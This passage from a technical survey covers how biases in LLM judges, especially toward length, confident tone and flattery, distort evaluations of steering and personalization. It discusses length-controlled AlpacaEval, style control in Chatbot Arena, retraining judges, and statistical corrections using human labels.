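Matching on length can also select unusual cases. Pairs of similar length may be those where the role had little influence on the answer, which could explain a smaller effect among them. A researcher could instead ask the model for a fixed number of words in both conditions, although Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a model with a role may not comply.

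Length matching suits studies of flattery or confident tone, where length is a side effect, but not studies of verbosity, because it removes the trait that the researcher is trying to change.

### Combining the designs

These designs work better together. Suppose ordinary answers score 6 out of 10 for two users, one who likes detail and one who likes brevity. Placebo answers, which have the same length but sound more personal, score 6.8 for both. With a real profile, the answers score 7.6 for the first user and 7.0 for the second.

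The real profiles gain an average of 1.3 points over ordinary answers (1.6 and 1.0) and 0.5 over the placebo (0.8 and 0.2). If the judge's length bias is equally strong in both directions and the profiles changed the length equally, the effect of matching the user is 0.5 and the judge's bias is 0.3. A study with only the first profile and no placebo would have reported 1.6, more than three times the true effect.

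| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way steering | A constant preference for the trait as the whole explanation | Gains shared by both directions, and judges that react unevenly |
| Measuring the change without a judge | Mistaking a model's uneven response for judge bias | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Random or shuffled vector | A gain from disturbing the model in any direction | The judge's preference for the trait |
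| Placebo prompt or profile | Credit for merely sounding personal | Any difference in style between the placebo and the real steering |
| Random preferences | Average credit for a model that ignores the user | The true size of the effect, chance in a single draw, and realism |
| Judge swap | A bias specific to one judge | Biases that the judges share |
| Length matching | Length as the whole explanation | Other features of style, and unrepresentative pairs |

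## Correcting the judge or its scores

Matching on length discards a lot of data when steering makes nearly every answer longer. Length control keeps all the pairs and uses a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred had the answers been equally long. Researchers can also retrain the judge, change its prompt, or correct its scores with human labels. Most of these methods come from work on comparing chatbots, and some give misleading results when the steering target is a trait like length.

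### Length control

Length control comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a chatbot answers 805 instructions. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a baseline model (also GPT-4 Turbo) and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers at first didn't correct for the judge's preference for long answers because the human raters in their data had a similar bias. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's preference.

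Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

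The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 0.85 becomes about 70%. The model term is the general advantage of model *m* over the baseline *b*. In the length term, Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to the difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline.

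The second step sets Δ*L* to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the resulting probabilities over all the instructions:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible, which amounts to steering length in both directions. All figures are win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers.

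| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Standard: raw | Standard: adjusted | Verbose: raw | Verbose: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

With the verbose prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3%, but only 51.6% after adjusting for length, so length accounts for nearly all of the gain. The adjusted win rates still rise from concise to verbose for all three models. This may be because the concise answers left out something useful, or because the length term doesn't capture all of the judge's bias.

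The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that developers can still influence the adjusted score. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow length instructions had an adjusted win rate that varied between 23% and 29%, depending only on the length requested.

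### Adjusting for formatting and tone

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the idea to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a regression that gives each a strength score. They added to this regression the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. They divided the length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as 0.33, while 500 against 520 counts as 0.02.

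GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. Step-by-step answers to reasoning problems, for example, may be longer and more often correct, and the regression would attribute some of that quality to length.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the adjustment to traits closer to flattery by adding the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash rated from very negative to very positive. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

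This adjustment uses a language model to measure tone, so that model's own biases can affect the correction. It also wouldn't remove all the effect of flattery, since a neutral-sounding answer can still agree with everything the user believes.

Researchers now also use length control to evaluate personalization. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to adapt its answers to user profiles and reported length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o. They left the instruction term out of the regression. With their method, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 64.1%, compared with 53.1% with standard reinforcement learning. Length control makes it less likely that the gain came from longer answers. But the regression has one length coefficient for all users, so it can't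 distinguish a user who wanted a long answer from one who didn't.

### When length is the target

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the judge's verdict. Their method estimates the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through length. Like length matching, it suits studies of flattery or confident tone, but it removes the effect under study when verbosity is the target.

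Suppose a model steered toward verbosity beats the unsteered model 70% of the time. The terms inside the logistic function then sum to 0.85. If the regression attributes all of that to length, the model term is 0 and the adjusted win rate is 50%.

The length-corrected score correctly shows that the judge had no reason to prefer the steered answers apart from their length. It would be wrong to conclude that the steering failed, because it did make the answers longer, as a word count would show.

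With a fit score, the adjustment also removes credit that the steering deserves, because longer answers suit a user who wants detail. In the illustrative model, the judge rewards length *T* through two terms, *m* · *d* · *T* for matching the target and *b* · *T* for length itself. If a study steers only toward longer answers, the direction *d* is always 1 and the regression estimates only the sum of the two coefficients, *m* + *b*. Setting the length difference to zero then removes the reward for matching the target along with the bias.

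A regression on data from both directions can estimate *b* as the coefficient on *T* and *m* as the coefficient on *d* · *T*, so the researcher can subtract only the bias. This also works when the model moved further in one direction than in the other, provided that the judge's score changes linearly with length.

Sometimes the data can't separate the model term from the length term at all. Suppose every steered answer is 200 words longer than the unsteered one. The length term then has the same value in every pair, and the verdicts reveal only the sum of the two terms. All three of these explanations fit a raw win rate of 70% equally well:

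| Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| −0.41 | 1.26 | 70% | 40% |

This can happen even when the added length varies between answers. Suppose steering adds 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of 50. In AlpacaEval's formula, an answer that is 100 words longer gets a tanh value of 0.96, and one that is 300 words longer gets 1.00. The length term hardly varies, even though the second answer gained three times as many words. The adjusted win rate becomes less trustworthy as steering lengthens answers more consistently.

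The software will still report a number. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on the length coefficient, so the regression attributes an effect to the model term when either term could explain it. In the 200-word example, the adjusted win rate would move toward 70%, but only because of this penalty.

Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to prevent a form of cheating. If a developer cuts a model's worst answers to a few characters, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win far more often at full length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted one was 25.9%. The penalty lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Steering toward brevity could inflate the adjusted rate by accident, since Bhandari and Wade's strongest steering produced empty answers and length control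 would offset part of the resulting drop in win rate.

To separate the two terms, a study needs differences in length that steering didn't cause. A researcher could ask both the steered and the unsteered model for answers of several lengths, so that some steered answers are no longer than the unsteered ones. Dubois and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which averages the win rate among pairs in which the model's answer is longer with the win rate among pairs in which it is shorter. This method makes the problem easier to notice, because if steered answers are always longer, the second group is empty and the researcher can't calculate the average.

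### Retraining the judge

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the judge itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation on the reward models from their rewriting experiments. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as sycophancy, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They kept the chosen response unchanged and still preferred. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

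Across the five features, the reward models' average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Most of this improvement came from vagueness and jargon, whose miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points for length, and for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before retraining, the reward models already chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, and the new data made them choose it even less often. Because the human votes on sycophancy were so inconsistent, a rise of about 4 points is weak evidence of harm, but it suggests that developers should measure the direction of a judge's bias before training against it.

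Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench. GPT-4o wrote new rejected responses that contained subtle errors but strongly displayed a feature such as length or assertiveness. It then checked whether the chosen response was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the examples. They trained the reward models to score the chosen response above all the rejected ones at once. They trained the prompted judge first on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and then with a reward for each correct verdict.

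The table compares this with training on ordinary preference data. Bias sensitivity is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on rewritten pairs | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
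| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Bias sensitivity fell by more than half in both reward models, and most of the reduction came from the new data. When the researchers changed only the data and kept the ordinary training method, the Qwen reward model's sensitivity still fell from 33.3% to 14.4%. Both models improved slightly on RewardBench, a general test, but lost 2.6 and 4 points on JudgeBench, a harder one.

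However, bias-aware training probably taught the judges to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer. After the training, all three judges did better on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, by 5 to 6.5 points, while a judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. For most of the biases, the feature in the rewritten pairs appears in the worse response and is missing from the better one. Rewriting may also have made some of the worse responses easier to reject, but the same pairs were harder for the judges without bias-aware training.

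### Can a retrained judge still recognise the trait?

Neither study tested whether the retrained judges could still detect when a user wants the trait. In the illustrative model, the aim is to bring *b* to zero without changing *m*. But the new training examples show the trait only in rejected responses. None of them teaches the judge to reward a long answer when a user asks for one, so the training could reduce *m* as well.

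Suppose that retraining changes *m* from 0.5 to 0.3 and *b* from 0.3 to −0.1. With *x* = 1, steering toward more of the trait now gains 0.2 instead of 0.8, and steering toward less gains 0.4 instead of 0.2. A researcher who steered only toward more of the trait might conclude that the original result was almost entirely bias, although the true effect was 0.5. Two-way steering would reveal the new bias, but the average gain would be 0.3, and the researcher couldn't tell from it that the judge had become less sensitive to the target.

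A direct test would give the judge the same long and short answers under two prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation and the other for a brief one. A good judge should choose the long answer for the first prompt and the short answer for the second. If it picks the short answer both times, the training has replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones.

The risk is probably greater for reward models. They output a single number for overall quality, so a researcher can't ask them how long or flattering an answer is. A researcher can ask a prompted judge a new question, and a judge that has learned to reason about flattery may still be able to identify it. Even so, it's safer to compare quality with a retrained judge and measure the trait separately, with a word count, a reversed opinion or an untrained judge.

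### Changing the judge's prompt

Changing a judge's prompt takes less compute than retraining it and works with judges whose weights aren't public. Soumik compared nine strategies, including scoring rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, and majority votes over repeated calls, across five judges. One common strategy is order swapping, where the judge compares each pair in both orders and the pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

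Order swapping raised all five judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench, where people had labelled 24% of the sampled pairs as ties. For four of the judges, the gain was at most 3 points and could have been chance. The results were different on LLMBar, where one response in each pair is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. The table shows the percentage of LLMBar pairs that each judge got right.

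| Judge | Basic prompt | Order swapping | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Order swapping lowered the accuracy of every judge, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama are too large to be due to chance. This is partly because of how LLMBar is scored. Each pair has a correct answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. If a judge's verdict depends on the order in 20% of pairs, the judge will get about half of those right when it sees only one order, and swapping will turn them all into ties. Accuracy then falls by 10 points, even though the judge's ability hasn't changed.

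For a steering study, the more serious limitation is that swapping the order of the answers doesn't address these biases, since a long answer is equally long in either position. The judges in Soumik's tests had almost no preference for either position anyway.

Step-by-step reasoning did at least as well as the basic prompt for every judge on LLMBar. It also reduced the preference for heavily formatted text, for example from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But no strategy reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge, and the combined strategy can increase it while raising a judge's agreement with people (see the section on verbosity).

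### Correcting the score with human labels

Another approach is to leave the judge as it is, measure how often it makes mistakes, and correct the overall result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. People label a sample of the answers to estimate two rates. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

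If the true share of good answers is θ, the share *p* that the judge accepts consists of the good answers it accepts correctly and the bad ones it accepts by mistake:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a researcher steers a model toward a confident tone and asks a judge whether each answer is correct. The true rate is 40% with and without steering, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers in both cases. But it rejects 90% of the wrong answers from the unsteered model and only 70% of the wrong answers from the steered one, because they sound more convincing. The judge's acceptance rates are

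$$p_{\text{unsteered}} = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

$$p_{\text{steered}} = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

The study would report an improvement of 12 percentage points where there is none. With labels for both sets of answers, the correction recovers the truth:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{unsteered}} = \frac{0.42 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.40, \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{steered}} = \frac{0.54 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.40$$

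To save money, the researcher might label only the unsteered answers and use the same specificity of 0.9 for both models. The corrected rate for the steered model would then be 0.44 / 0.8 = 55%, and the false improvement would grow to 15 points. When both models share the same correction, the formula divides the raw difference by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*. Since *J* is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, this magnifies any bias in the raw difference.

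Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49).

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared correction nearly tripled a difference that already had the wrong sign. Steering toward a trait the judge favours is a likely cause of this kind of mismatch, because it changes the features that mislead the judge.

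Separate labels for each model removed the confident error, but the interval, about −64 to +53 points, was then too wide to be useful. When *J* is near zero, the judge's verdicts contain almost no information about which answers are correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

A method called PPI++ copes better with poor judges. It starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the difference between the labelled sample and the full set of answers:

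$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of labelled answers that people accepted, and the two values of $\hat p$ are the judge's acceptance rates on all the answers and on the labelled ones. If people accept 40% of the labelled answers, and the judge accepts 54% of them and 56% of all the answers, a λ of 0.58 gives an estimate of 41.2%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts don't help predict the human labels, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on those labels.

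On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler still found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods he tested. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares these estimators. According to Fiedler, it shows that PPI++ makes better use of the labels than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

In the confident-tone example, suppose people label 100 random answers from each model, and the judge scores so many answers that its sampling error is negligible. The margin of error for the difference between the models would be about 15 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula, 10 with PPI++, and 14 if the researcher ignored the judge and compared the human labels directly. With this few labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone.

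Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* and its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction, but sharing one isn't necessarily safe even if the interval includes zero. On a set of mathematics questions where it included zero, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly equal.

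Human labels have an advantage over length control in steering studies because the researcher decides what the labels measure. If people label whether an answer suits a user who wants detail, the correction removes only the judge's errors and keeps the credit for useful length. The researcher also doesn't need to know in advance which feature biases the judge.

But the correction treats the human labels as the truth. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers missed many more factual errors when the answers sounded assertive. If a judge made the same mistake, labels like theirs would make it look accurate. For confident tone, the labels should come from people who check each answer against a reliable source, and for flattery, from people who know whether the user's claim was true.

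## What judge bias does to claims of personalized alignment

If a model has adapted to a user, its answer should suit this user better than a good generic answer would, and it should also suit this user better than it suits other people. A study that compares the adapted model only with the unadapted one tests just the first claim, so it cannot rule out that the adapted answer won because it was longer or warmer and would have won for any user.

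Suppose Ana likes detail and Ben likes brevity. A model writes a long answer for Ana and a short one for Ben. Each answer deserves 6 out of 10 for its intended reader and 4 for the other. A generic, medium-length answer deserves 5 for both. The judge is biased toward length, so it adds 3 points to the long answer and 1.5 to the generic one.

| | Long answer, written for Ana | Generic answer | Short answer, written for Ben |
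|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for Ana | 9 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Judge's score for Ben | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

Compared with the generic answer, the adaptation seems to gain 2.5 points for Ana and lose 0.5 for Ben, although the true gain is 1 point for each. Even when scoring for Ben, the judge rates Ana's long answer above his short one. But the long answer scores 2 points higher for Ana than for Ben, and the short answer scores 2 points higher for Ben than for Ana. These last two comparisons each use a single text, so the judge's preference for some texts over others can't affect them.

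In symbols, let the judge's score for user *u* and answer *y* be

$$S(u, y) = M(u, y) + B(y) + A(u)$$

where *M* is the match between user and answer, *B* is whatever the judge likes about the answer regardless of the user, and *A* is how generously it scores for that user. With $y_a$ written for Ana and $y_b$ for Ben, the swap gives

$$D = [S(a, y_a) - S(b, y_a)] + [S(b, y_b) - S(a, y_b)]$$

*B* and *A* cancel, which leaves only the match. Here *D* is 2 + 2 = 4, as it would be with an unbiased judge.

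A positive *D* supports only the second claim. *D* could still be 4 if both adapted answers were full of mistakes and the generic answer was better for everyone. *D* also depends on the judge's idea of what suits each user. If the assistant and the judge both assume that retired people want simple answers, *D* will be positive even for a retired user who doesn't. Arbitrary Preference Mapping avoids this by assigning preferences at random, but a study of real users can't do that.

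### Who gets to see the profile

Hong and colleagues ran a similar experiment on UXBench Pro. Seven assistants answered 1,000 real requests, once with the user's profile in the prompt and once without. A judge then compared the two answers, also either with or without the profile. The judge was a reward model trained on cases where users had asked for a new answer, on the assumption that they preferred the second one.

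The judge preferred the profile-free answer in 62.5% of pairs when it was not given the user's profile, and in 54.8% when it was. The answers were the same both times, so the 7.7-point difference came entirely from giving the judge the profile. A study that always withheld the profile from the judge would have made personalization look worse than it was. But even with the profile, the judge preferred the profile-free answer more often than not, so the first claim failed on average.

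When the judge scored the answers with scrambled profiles, the shift fell by 57%. About 4.4 of the 7.7 points therefore depended on the profile belonging to the right user, while the other 3.3 appeared with somebody else's profile too. Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to matching rather than to the mere presence of a profile, but by their figures matching explains a little over half of it. Perhaps a judge given any profile gives higher scores to answers that sound written for someone.

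The overall win rate also averages over large differences between users. Profiles include how often a user clicks "like" or "dislike", and in what proportion. With the informed judge, adapted answers won 62.8% of comparisons for users described as expressive and 61.3% for critical ones, but only 39.5% for silent users and 38.1% for those who rarely gave feedback. These last two groups made up about two thirds of the sample. With all five groups weighted equally, adapted answers won 49.9% of comparisons.

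Matching accounted for 66% of the effect among expressive users and 34% among silent ones. It probably can't do much for silent users, since someone who never clicks a button gives little evidence of which answers they like. None of the users rated the new answers, so the low win rate might mean that personalization serves silent users badly, or only that the reward model has learned an odd association with that kind of profile.

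Profiles were most useful at the start of a conversation. Adapted answers won 50.2% of comparisons at the start and 41.2% when there was earlier dialogue, presumably because that dialogue already showed what the user wanted.

### Shorter answers can hide personalization

Most assistants shortened their answers when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often the judge preferred the adapted ones, with a correlation of 0.96 across the seven assistants. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that didn't systematically shorten its answers and the only one whose adapted answers won in all five groups, with win rates from 57.1% to 72%. But it ranked sixth in overall quality.

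A judge's bias toward length can make steering look better than it is, but when evaluating personalized alignment it could also make steering look worse. If that bias outweighs the judge's attention to the user (*b* > *m* in the illustrative model), an assistant that correctly gives a shorter answer to someone who wants one will lose points for it.

This is only a correlation across seven assistants, and one unusual assistant like GPT-5.5 could account for much of it. The shorter answers may also have left out something useful, in which case the judge was right to mark them down. But there is reason to suspect the judge of bias, because the requests came from conversations in which the user had given negative feedback. Verbosity was one of the three most common faults in the original answers, so some of these users probably wanted less text.

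A researcher might be able to settle this with the data by checking whether the judge picks a shorter answer more often for users whose original answer was too long than for other users. If it doesn't, its verdicts on the shortened answers are weak evidence of whether the assistants adapted well.

### How well judges track what users want

Two recent studies give very different impressions of whether a model can judge personalization at all.

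The encouraging result comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a rubric of about five points that this user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators and a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, then scored both answers against the rubric. The judge and the annotators favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs.

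*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports discouraging results. The researchers extracted facts about users from real conversations, such as "user is a Java developer", and had five models answer new questions with and without the relevant facts. Given each fact, three people rated which answer they preferred, from 1 for the generic answer to 5 for the personalized one. In 54.6% of cases the personalized answer did no better than a tie. Five model judges' ratings had correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with the human average, and reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3.

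These numbers aren't directly comparable because an agreement rate and a correlation are different measures. The tasks also differ, and that probably explains most of the gap.

| | Ma and colleagues | *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge knew | The points this user wanted covered | A fact about the user |
| How the answers differed | One followed the points, one avoided them | One used the facts, one didn't |
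| What the raters decided | Whether the answer covered the points | Which answer they preferred, given the fact |
| Agreement between judge and people | 97.5% of pairs | Correlation of 0.11 to 0.38 |

In Ma and colleagues' task, the judge only has to check whether an answer contains what the user wants, which somebody has already worked out. The pairs were also easy to judge. Annotators favoured the answer that followed the rubric in 2,827 of 2,830, so a judge that always picked that answer would have agreed with them 99.9% of the time.

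Even on these pairs, the judge was less reliable about the size of the difference than about its direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the two kinds of answer 0.97 and 0.12 on average, while the judge rated them 0.86 and 0.39. A steering study that relied on the judge would have reported an average difference of 0.47, compared with 0.85 in the human ratings.

On the same benchmark, the best judge model picked the right answer at most 75.9% of the time when it had no rubric or other information about the user. Guessing would give 50%, and Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between what these users wanted and what most people want. The answers that avoided the rubric were also slightly less helpful in general, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.55 out of 5 compared with about 4.9 for the others. So a judge that knows nothing about a user can look as if it understands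 them fairly well.

Pasting the user's past questions into the judge's prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a predicted rubric. These judges seem to be good at checking a response against a user's known wishes but bad at inferring those wishes.

The low correlations in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* are partly due to disagreement among the three raters, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. By a rough calculation, a fourth person like them would correlate with their average at about 0.44, so the best judges were not far behind another human. A judge that captured everything the three raters had in common could still reach about 0.77, which none of the judges approached. The raters were also outside annotators guessing what would suit a stranger, so the users themselves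 might have disagreed with all three.

Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge overrates everything. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation of the five, at 0.376, but its average rating was 4.02, compared with 3.18 from people. Personalization would look like a clear success with Llama as the judge, although it was close to a tie with the human raters.

Part of the problem may be that models treat too many facts about the user as relevant. When asked whether a fact about the user should affect the answer to a question, people said yes about 20% of the time and models 40% to 60%. One small model labelled the fact that a user was "creative" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The models also agreed with each other more than with people. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, pairs of models averaged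 0.60, pairs of people 0.43, and a model paired with a person 0.30. Replacing one model judge with another would therefore not expose this mistake.

The facts in a user's profile may also be wrong. Annotators doubted or rejected many of those extracted from real conversations, most often because the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. An answer can therefore match the profile without suiting the user.

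Hong and colleagues had the advantage of testing their judge on users' own choices. On 800 pairs of answers, it picked the user's preferred answer 76.9% of the time without the user's profile and 81.9% with it. The whole gain came from pairs where the choice depended on the user's preferred style or long-term preferences. For style alone, accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, and all 18 prompted judges also improved on these pairs.

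Human annotators who saw the conversation but not the profile were right 82.7% of the time overall, and 80.7% on style. Apparently, an attentive reader could see most of what decided these choices without knowing the user. The judge's result may therefore not show that it can track individuals, because the profile may have helped it detect what people could see without it.

The researchers also altered the profiles. An empty placebo profile changed accuracy by 0.1 points, and reversing every facet changed it by 7.3 points, so the judge responds to the content. It is less clear whether it responds correctly, because a stricter test of whether the user's technical proficiency shifted its judgments in the right direction showed no significant effect.

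### Swapping in somebody else's data

A researcher can show the judge a user's past judgments instead of a description of the user. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared two chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could answer "neutral". The researchers gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's past judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, and had it predict that person's verdict on a new pair.

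This beat a judge with no examples by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness, averaged over all variants. But examples of any kind might help a model understand the task, so He and colleagues repeated the test with examples from other annotators.

| Accuracy (%) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the same person | 47.7 | 51.5 |
| Examples from other people | 45.0 | 47.1 |

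Both differences are statistically significant, so the judge learned something about the individual, but not much. A predictor that always gave each person's most frequent verdict, such as "neutral", did about as well as the whole method.

The judge also had trouble with the cases that mattered most, the 20% to 23% where the annotator disagreed with the majority. It predicted the annotator's verdict correctly in about 36% of them. Guessing at random among the three options would score 33%, and He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority view would score 0.

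The best results came from adding the annotators' reasons. With eight examples and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, up from 48.2% and 50% with no examples. Recordings of what the annotators clicked on tended to make predictions worse. When a judge has to stand in for a particular user, asking that user to explain a few choices is probably more useful than logging their behaviour.

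The choice of replacement data can matter as much as the decision to swap. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this without a judge. Its models performed tasks such as writing a news headline in a particular author's style, with records of that author's earlier work in the prompt. The score compared the probability the model assigned to the author's actual text with and without those records.

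| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| The user's own | +0.041 |
| Similar records from other users | +0.024 |
| Random records from other users | +0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | +0.005 |

A gain of 0.041 makes each token of the real text about 4% more probable. About 41% of this gain depended on whose records were used. The other 59% remained when the researchers replaced the user's records with other users' records matched on subject, length and relevance to the request. If they had swapped only whole profiles, they would have concluded that nearly 90% of the gain was personal. That estimate would have been too high because another user's profile is usually about other subjects, so it gives less information about the task as well as about the person.

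A study that swaps user profiles should match them as closely as it can. Replacing a software engineer's profile with a retired gardener's will lower the fit score for a question about Python, even if the model has learned nothing about how either of them likes to be answered.

Liu and colleagues' score has its own weakness, since it measures imitation and people don't always want a model to write as they do. Someone who asks for help with a headline may want a better one than they would have written.

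### A model can move without getting closer

Adaptation always changes something, so a visible change isn't enough to show that it succeeded. A model trained on a group's opinions may become blunter without coming closer to what the group thinks. Checking whether it has come closer requires data from that group.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used data from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. The study adapted four small models to 13 American demographic groups in three ways, producing 156 adapted models. One method only named the group in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on replies that argued for the group's most common answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to make those replies more probable than replies arguing for other answers.

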